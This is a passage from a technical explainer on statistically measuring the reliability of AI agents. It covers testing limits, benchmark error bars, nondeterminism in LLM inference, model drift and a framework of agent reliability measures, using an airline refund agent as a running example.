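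The target is more reasonable than the testing time suggests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that fails once in a billion hours has about a 10 percent chance of failing in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems. They also point out that the aviation requirement at the time excluded software faults.

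In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

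Fixing bugs during testing doesn't get around this. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures less than quadrupled.

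Littlewood and Strigini also approach the question through Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it. For a tester who starts with no opinion, the chance that software runs for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*R* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50 percent chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 10 percent chance of another 9,000. A tester who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion. If she has time to test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million, she must already be nearly convinced, before testing, that the system can run that long without failing.

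### What else can count

Littlewood and Strigini consider other evidence that could supply that prior belief, such as the maker's record. If a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, a tester with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, and the calculation assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. Engineers can also compute a system's reliability from that of its parts, but the result depends on how well they have modelled the connections. Mathematical proofs are another source, but they can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

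The most promising source of evidence is probably gradual change, where each version differs only slightly from one that has run for years, but even a small change can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining all these kinds of evidence lets testers demonstrate higher reliability, though not nearly enough for the highest targets. The outlook seems worse for AI agents because their providers often replace the whole model at once.

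They prefer to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability figures. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants used separate safety mechanisms to provide the rest of the reliability they needed. Testers can check a claim of one failure in 10,000 with about 30,000 failure-free trials. An airline could do something similar by having ordinary software block any refund larger than the ticket price.

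Measurement can still be useful at lower levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that people who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system receives one input a day in real use and a test takes a tenth of a second, their expected testing time drops from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. A refund agent is somewhat similar, because tests can skip the time between requests. Preparing the answer key is more likely to limit testing, since someone has to work out the right decision for each of the 3,000 requests.

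### Errors over many steps

The formula for a clean record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that an agent completes a task of *n* steps, if the steps fail independently and any failure ruins the task. With a 1 percent failure rate and 100 steps,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish 95 percent of such tasks, it could afford only about one failure in 2,000 steps.

This formula is popular in arguments about AI agents, but both of its assumptions can fail. An agent that opens the wrong booking may notice that the name doesn't match and look again. If it corrects nine errors out of ten, its uncorrected error rate falls to 0.1 percent per step and it completes about 90 percent of its tasks.

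Errors may also cluster. An agent might misread one request in a hundred at the start and get every step of that task wrong, but make no other mistakes. Its failure rate per step would still be 1 percent, yet it would complete 99 percent of its tasks. Milder clustering seems likely in practice, because an agent's early output becomes part of the input for its later steps. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of a coding agent in which a difference of a single phrase near the start led the agent to search for code in different places, and one run succeeded while the other failed.

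Testing whole tasks is safer. After 59 complete runs with no failure, a tester can put the success rate above 95 percent without assuming anything about how steps depend on each other. This takes about as much work as checking the steps separately, since 59 runs of 100 steps contain 5,900 steps.

Independence matters even more when one system checks another. Suppose two agents each make a mistake on 1 percent of requests, and the airline pays only when both approve. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on one request in 10,000. If all the mistakes instead happen on the hardest tenth of requests, where each agent fails 10 percent of the time, both will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one request in 1,000. This can happen even if the agents share no code, as long as the same requests are difficult for both, an explanation Littlewood and Strigini give for joint failures of separately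 written programs.

Experiments support the worry that failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli report that the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. They advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components fail independently.

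### The error bar on a benchmark score

So far the tasks themselves have been fixed. Usually, though, people read a benchmark score as a sign of how a system would do on other tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set. If a system answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

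SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A score of 60 percent on 100 requests has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the interval runs from about 50 to 70 percent. With 1,000 requests it runs from 57 to 63 percent.

Repeated runs shrink only part of this error. With *K* runs per question, the formula becomes

SE = √((Var(*x*) + E[*x*(1 − *x*)]/*K*)/*n*)

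With five runs on each of 100 requests, agent B's standard error drops from 4.9 points to 2.2. Agent A's stays at 4.9, because its extra runs repeat the first result on each request. A tester who treated all 500 of agent A's runs as separate requests would report a standard error less than half the true one. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second run per question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of extra runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

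Related questions cause the same problem. Some benchmarks include many questions about one text, or one question translated into several languages. When Miller accounted for these groups in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives. Similarly, if an inspector translates 100 refund messages into ten languages, the resulting 1,000 messages are not independent.

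Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of variation, unless someone wants to know how the system behaves at that temperature. If agent B decides by a single draw with a 60 percent chance of the right answer, temperature zero would raise its score to 100 percent. That score would be precise, but it wouldn't measure the agent the airline actually uses.

Testers who compare two systems should give both the same questions and look at the difference on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for both systems, so much of the variation cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a tester who runs two models once each and compares only their totals needs a gap of about 11 points for statistical significance if both score around 50 percent, according to Wang (2025) in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Matching the questions and averaging over many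 runs can reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang finds that in such paired comparisons, the variation between runs is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so repeated runs are more useful than Miller's calculation for a single system might suggest.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of a whole benchmark each agent needs:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

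Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference the tester wants to detect. The two numbers in the bracket give a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With their median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. A single run can therefore easily hide a small improvement or show one that does not exist. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that σ differs between benchmarks and systems, so testers should estimate it for their own case.

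Their calculation covers only the variation between runs of the same 500 tasks. After 36 runs, a tester may be confident that one agent is a point better on those tasks, but she needs more tasks to be confident that it would be better on 500 others. In an example with no variation between runs, Miller finds that it takes 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and suggests that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000. The selection of questions adds no uncertainty if the claim is only about those exact questions. Wang compares this case to a driving theory test whose questions are public.

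Many specialised benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, tend to give error bars that are far too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if an agent gets 20 out of 20 requests right, the standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, which implies that the agent never fails, but the exact equation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 14 percent on its failure rate.

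### Which conditions the trials cover

More trials reduce random error, but not error from choices the tester held fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the model, the temperature and the scoring method among these choices.

A sample that looks broad can still leave some conditions almost untested. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 3,000 requests from the normal week in the earlier example, which puts the bound on its failure rate at 0.1 percent. Only 60 of those requests involve two airlines, so the bound for them alone is about 3/60, or 5 percent. In the holiday week, when 30 percent of requests involve two airlines, an agent that failed on 5 percent of them would get 1.5 percent of all requests wrong, fifteen times the bound from the full sample.

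Pan and colleagues use the term "reliability triangle" for the three things a claim that an AI system is reliable needs: a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the conditions the claim covers) and documented evidence. They want engineers to state all three together, because changing any one changes the claim.

An airline testing an agent could report two quite different failure rates from the same runs, depending on how it defines failure. τ-bench mostly checks whether the database ends up in the right state, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass after issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm. Pan and colleagues would count that as a failure, along with privacy breaches and other unauthorised actions. They would count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks the information to decide and passes the case to a human.

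The envelope covers the intended users, the mix of inputs, the tools, and any attacks or gradual changes that the engineers expect. A failure count also needs a measure of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues show why, using reports from companies that tested self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 cases in which a car left autonomous mode and Zoox reported 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. Waymo's rate also seemed to fall slightly over time, but the researchers could no longer distinguish the decline from chance once they accounted for the events varying more from month to month than independent events would.

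The evidence holds only as long as these conditions stay materially the same. Pan and colleagues say that when someone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the documents that an agent searches, engineers should record the change and retest the affected parts. A new model surely matters, unlike a new logo on the booking page, but a reworded instruction may or may not matter, and engineers can find out only by running more trials.

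Repairing a program can invalidate earlier test results. Littlewood and Strigini point out that fixing one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. To be confident that the repaired program is at least as reliable as before, testers have to watch it run without failure for a long time again. If the change was small, the earlier trials are still a reason for optimism, but testers can't add the new trials to the old count.

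Retesting could become expensive for an airline that relies on a hosted model. If the provider updates the model every month, the airline may need 3,000 new trials without a mistake each month to keep claiming at most one mistake in a thousand requests. If the provider changes the model without telling anyone, the airline won't know that it has to test again.

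## Experiments that repeat the same input

The simplest experiment on an AI system is to send it the same request again. Researchers have repeated requests moments apart, when the model should not have changed, and months apart, when it may have.

Most of the short-interval tests use temperature zero. This setting removes random sampling, so two runs of the same request should produce identical text, but hosted models often return different text.

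### Ten runs at temperature zero

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models that are now old, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the other settings fixed. On some sets, accuracy was 5 to 15 percentage points higher in the best run than in the worst.

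GPT-4o's results on four of the sets show how much depends on the task:

| Question set | Right in all ten runs | Right at least once | Same answer in all ten runs | Identical text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| European history | 72.1% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 57.8% | 89.0% | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 44.0% | 88.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

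On 44 percent of the mathematics questions, GPT-4o was right in some runs and wrong in others, at a setting that many users expect to be deterministic. The wording varied far more than the answers. Differences in wording may not matter to a human reader, but Atil and colleagues point out that a program that extracts the answer from the text can fail when the format changes.

Models that wrote longer answers were less stable, as one would expect if every token carries a small risk of coming out differently.

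The researchers also ran the smaller Llama 3 model on their own machines without the usual techniques for serving many users quickly, and its output was the same every time. They suspected that hosted services cause the variation by processing many customers' requests together, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to those services.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it goes from left to right, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

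The same thing happens in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. The next number after 1 in this format is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is too small to change the total, which stays at 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

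A language model needs an enormous number of sums to compute each token's score, so different orders of addition can give slightly different scores.

### From server load to a different answer

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order always gets the same total, so rounding can explain the variation only if something changes the order between runs.

Many engineers blamed the chips when the same input gave different outputs. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which work on many parts of a calculation at once. If a GPU added each partial result as it arrived, the order of addition would depend on which part finished first. Yuan and colleagues also mention this explanation.

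In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the order in which parallel calculations finish is mostly not why language models give different outputs for the same input. They multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. Programmers have largely removed operations that depend on this order from the software that generates text.

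The outputs vary because of how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, so batches are larger when it is busy. The way the software divides the sums among the processor's cores depends on the size of the batch. With a large batch, each core can handle complete sums for its own share of the requests. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum into pieces, gives each piece to a different core and adds up the partial totals.

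A refund request sent at 3 a.m. may therefore have its numbers added in a different order from the same request sent at noon. The order depends on how many other requests the server is handling, which the passenger can't see or control, but not on what those requests contain. If the airline could replay every request the server was handling at that moment, in the same batches, it would get the same answer again. So an engineer can truthfully call the server deterministic even though every user sees its answers vary.

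A tiny change in the scores usually makes no difference because one token is well ahead of the others, but it can change the output when two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which a model's next word was likely to be either "know" or "have". In one set-up "know" led by 49.75 to 43.91 percent, and in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent, so at temperature zero the model wrote different words in the two runs.

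After the first differing word, the texts diverge further, because that word is part of the input for everything that follows. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server with other traffic. The two texts for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After it, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

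Horace He's team sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so scoring the answers for accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

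At higher temperatures, rounding changes the probabilities used to sample each token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this effect is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A refund agent that is 60 percent likely to approve a request falls in the range where the effect is significant.

### Number formats and hardware

Like batch size, the type and number of GPUs can change the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues ran four fairly small open-weight models on mathematics and programming benchmarks at temperature zero. They used twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

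The worst case was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, on a 2024 mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, or almost three of the competition's 30 problems. The standard deviation would be about the same if a coin toss decided whether each answer was correct. The length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem.

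The same model's score varied much less on a set of 500 mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. More than 90 percent of its answers still differed somewhere in their text between runs. Errors added on some problems and avoided on others largely cancelled out over 500 problems, which doesn't happen reliably over 30.

In FP32, only 2.2 percent of the texts differed. The researchers say this format doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34 percent less memory than FP32, and less than 3.4 percent of the texts differed.

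Yuan and colleagues also averaged scores over repeated runs. With 64 runs of every competition problem at a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation between set-ups fell below 1 point for all four models. For a stable score, they recommend either many runs with error bars or a single run in FP32. Many runs are probably the better choice for studying a system in use, because its users don't get answers computed in FP32.

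### What identical output costs

He's team fixed the problem by rewriting the routines that add numbers so that they use the same order for every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with a better one.

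Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, have since added similar modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes vLLM's, which works on chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. An airline with an open-weight model can therefore get the same output for the same input by changing a setting, if it accepts slower responses.

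Making one request's output reproducible can slow every request on the server. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process eleven requests together, only one of which needed the same output every time, and the whole batch slowed from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own method, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then checks that one request's tokens by recomputing them in blocks of constant size. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to that point and continues from there. With LLM-42, the batch reached 911 tokens per second.

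The system in *CoRun* (2026) pads batches with filler to give them a repeatable shape. *Vosti* (2026) argues for checking the entire server, because the parts that schedule requests and store intermediate results also affect what the arithmetic routines receive.

By late 2026, making outputs repeatable added little time. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in a fixed order, and that the order changes mainly because the software switches between routines as the load changes. They fixed the few values that determine which routine runs and tuned them for the expected traffic. Their system took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the ordinary software, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

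Xin and colleagues also measured how much the load matters to the user. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, from eight problems at a time to all of them at once, with temperature zero:

| Ordinary software, three levels of load | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems on which the answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
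| Accuracy at each level of load | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

Repeated runs gave different output on a large share of the problems, but the outcome was nearly always the same and the rate hardly changed. That is enough for an inspector who needs only the rate, but not for a passenger whose request is among the 2.5 percent where the outcome changed. These problems were also easy and had short solutions, and runs would probably diverge more often on longer tasks.

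Companies also have a reason to want identical output when they train models. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's attempts at a task and another adjusts the model based on their scores. If the two programs round differently, the second adjusts the model using slightly wrong probabilities. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary software, while a run with matching arithmetic stayed stable. Tests by He and colleagues showed a similar collapse, although a statistical correction also prevented it.

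Not every system needs this. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation inside a model from variation in the process that uses it, and argues that a company has to control only the variation in the process. The airline could do that by having ordinary software make the decision and using the model only to write the letter.

### What customers of hosted models can ask for

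People who use a hosted model don't automatically benefit from progress on open software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in its 2025 documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0.0. OpenAI introduced a seed setting for "mostly deterministic" output, along with a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company updates the model or its servers. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, tells customers that answers may still vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same.

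Some newer models give users less control over temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't let users set it. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic returns an error if a customer sets any temperature other than the default, so nobody can repeat Atil and colleagues' temperature-zero experiment on those models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for October 2026, setting the temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

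Results can be stable even when the text varies between runs. In the GPT-5 study, the model wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times, and about 96 percent of the test cases were valid each time. For 33 of the requirements, the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs. But GPT-5 has no setting for customers who need the same text twice.

### The same questions three months later

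Over longer periods, the model itself may change. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, by sending both versions of each model the same questions at a temperature of 0.1.

In the best-known test, researchers asked models whether a number was prime. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, and GPT-4's score fell from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse, and they took the result as proof.

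In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that "yes" was the right answer to every question. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that neither version could test for primes. The March version listed the divisors it had to check, then gave an answer without checking them.

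They distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from the long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Its behaviour also depends on later, cheaper adjustments, which companies make regularly and which can bring out or suppress an ability. The June version might still have had every ability of the March version.

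Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. On the expanded test, GPT-4's score fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99 percent of the numbers composite, so it scored close to half.

The revision's 84 percent is a weaker answer to the objection than it appears. The researchers drew their composites at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A system that used only the last digit to identify composites and called everything else prime would also score about 84 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed such easy cases from their own set. However, Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found mostly sound reasoning and seven correct conclusions, so the last digit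 may not fully explain the score.

They also asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4 got 83.6 percent of these questions right in March and 35.2 percent in June. This result is harder to explain away because the correct answers ranged up to 4, so always giving the same answer would be unlikely to produce the March score.

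In March, GPT-4 wrote out its steps, using about 2,160 characters per answer on average. In June, it ignored the instruction to think step by step and wrote about 10 characters. This is consistent with both a change in behaviour and a loss of ability. A single fixed prompt is enough to show that the behaviour changed, but to show that the June version had lost the ability, researchers would have to try various ways of getting it to write out the steps and see them all fail.

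The difference between losing an ability and needing a new prompt to use it may not matter much to a business. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that knowing the ability still exists is little comfort to a frustrated user. If an airline tuned its instructions to the March version, its refund agent could skip the fare rules in June even though the instructions hadn't changed.

Customers can avoid some of this by choosing a dated version of a model, for as long as the provider keeps it available. If they choose a general name instead, the model behind it may change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, "chat-latest" points to a model that the company regularly updates, most recently on 24 November 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for products. An inspector who recorded only "chat-latest" could not say afterwards which model she had tested.

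### When the service is faulty

Answers can also get worse even when nobody meant to change the model. Claude users began complaining about its answers in August 2025. The following month, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three separate faults in the company's servers and software.

One fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of requests. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

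On 25 August, a wrong setting began giving high probabilities to tokens that didn't belong, so some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the replies. Around the same time, engineers changed the code that selects tokens and exposed an old bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable ones. With certain batch sizes, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The engineers found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and that the bug came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

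The last fault would have looked to a user just like the harmless variation in the Feynman test. Both depend on batch size, which the user can't see. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That is compatible with He's findings, since adding numbers in a different order can change an answer but doesn't make answers worse on average.

Five test requests would probably have missed the misrouting in its early weeks, when it affected 0.8 percent of requests. At that rate, five independent requests have about a 4 percent chance of including an affected one, and a 95 percent chance requires about 370. Requests from one user weren't independent, because Anthropic's system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Some people therefore had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

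Anthropic's own tests also missed the faults. The company blames noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so tests that score only the final result miss the mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. It has since promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

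Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a smaller case, a bug in Agno's own toolkit, which sits between the customer and the model. When a developer set Claude's temperature to 0, the toolkit treated the zero as a missing setting and used the default, which is close to 1. Developers who had asked for the least random output got almost the most random output that Anthropic allowed, with no error message. An airline using the toolkit that wrote "temperature zero" in its replication files would have recorded a setting that never reached the model.

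### What an investigator could do with fixed output

If the refund agent always gave the same output for the same input, an investigator with the complete input could recreate a refusal exactly and see each step that led to it. She could also check a company's claim about which model it used. Xin and colleagues note that anyone with the same model, hardware and settings could run a request again and compare the results bit for bit.

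Faults would also be easier to detect if an agent always gave the same answer to the same request. Suppose a fault raises the agent's error rate from 6 to 7 percent. If its answers vary, a tester needs about 9,500 requests from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the increase. If its answers don't vary, she can store a few hundred of them and send the same requests every day. A single changed character would tell her that something is different, though not whether it is better or worse, and she would still miss a fault that affected none of her requests.

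This works only within one set-up. Xin and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee the same text if the hardware changes or if the values they fixed for a particular kind of traffic change. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, so it would need separate stored answers for each family.

Making a model's output repeatable doesn't correct its mistakes. When Xin and colleagues made the arithmetic deterministic, the Qwen model's accuracy under heavy load was 94.2 percent, about the same as before. With the same set-up, it would get the same 77 problems wrong every time.

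Repeating an input at temperature zero can also make a close call look like a firm decision. If an agent gives "refuse" a probability of 50.1 percent and its arithmetic never varies, it will refuse every time. After the airline moves to new servers, rounding differences might push that probability just below 50 percent, and the agent would then approve every time. An investigator who saw only the repeated refusals would have no warning of this, so she should ask for the token probabilities as well as the text.

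## Experiments that change the wording, the tools or the setting

An agent that always gives the same output for the same input may still decide differently when a passenger rewords her request. Real passengers write things like "flight got moved 4 hrs, refund pls". Booking systems also time out, and airlines change how their databases present dates. Testers can study how such differences affect the agent by changing one thing at a time and comparing the results with the unchanged version's.

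Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, did this with agents built on 15 language models. They first looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people assess their systems, and found four recurring questions. Does the system behave the same way every time under the same conditions? Does it keep working when conditions change? Can it tell when it is likely to fail? How bad are the consequences when it does? They call these dimensions consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and divide them into twelve measures:

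| Dimension | Measure | What the researchers calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How much the cost and time vary between runs |
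| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool names, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success came with higher confidence than a failure |
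| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when the agent did break a rule |

Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers exclude safety from this average because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still score well.

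### Scoring consistency

To score outcome consistency, the researchers run a task several times and find the share of successes, *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the mean over all tasks. Agents A and B are both right 60 percent of the time. Agent A either always succeeds or always fails on a given task, so *p* is 1 or 0 and its mean score is 1. Agent B has a *p* of 0.6 on every task, so its mean score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

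If an agent's outcome consistency is *c*, two runs of a randomly chosen task have the same result with probability (1 + *c*)/2, which is 52 percent for agent B.

However, a score based on only a few runs is usually too high, because a few runs often agree by luck. With *K* runs per task, the expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)/*K*. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04, and an agent that decided by coin toss would score 0.20 instead of 0.

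An earlier version of the study contained a mistake in this calculation. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website where they publish their scores, the researchers credit four readers who noticed it independently. The old formula divided the variance of the runs by the variance expected at that success rate, *p*(1 − *p*), and subtracted the result from 1. But the researchers had estimated the variance of the runs with a correction for small samples, which multiplies it by *K*/(*K* − 1), or 1.25 for five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software changed to 0. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got 0, the same as one that succeeded in three. The new formula gives 0.36 for four successes.

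The researchers blame the small-sample correction, but removing it would not have been enough. The ratio would then have been exactly 1 for every mixed task, and the score still zero. The new formula works because it divides by 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail task can have:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

Outsiders could find the mistake because the researchers had published the formula.

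### How the researchers disturbed the agents

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested each model on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and people typically answer more than 90 percent of them correctly. The researchers used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. In each task, a simulated passenger wants to change, cancel or book a flight.

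The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Then they changed the wording, the tools and the data formats in separate tests.

To vary the wording, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and half-sentences typical of real users. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version says that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris. This gives away two steps of the reasoning, so the new question is easier. GPT-4o was told to keep the meaning, but if it sometimes made tasks easier or harder, the prompt score reflects those changes in difficulty as well as sensitivity to wording.

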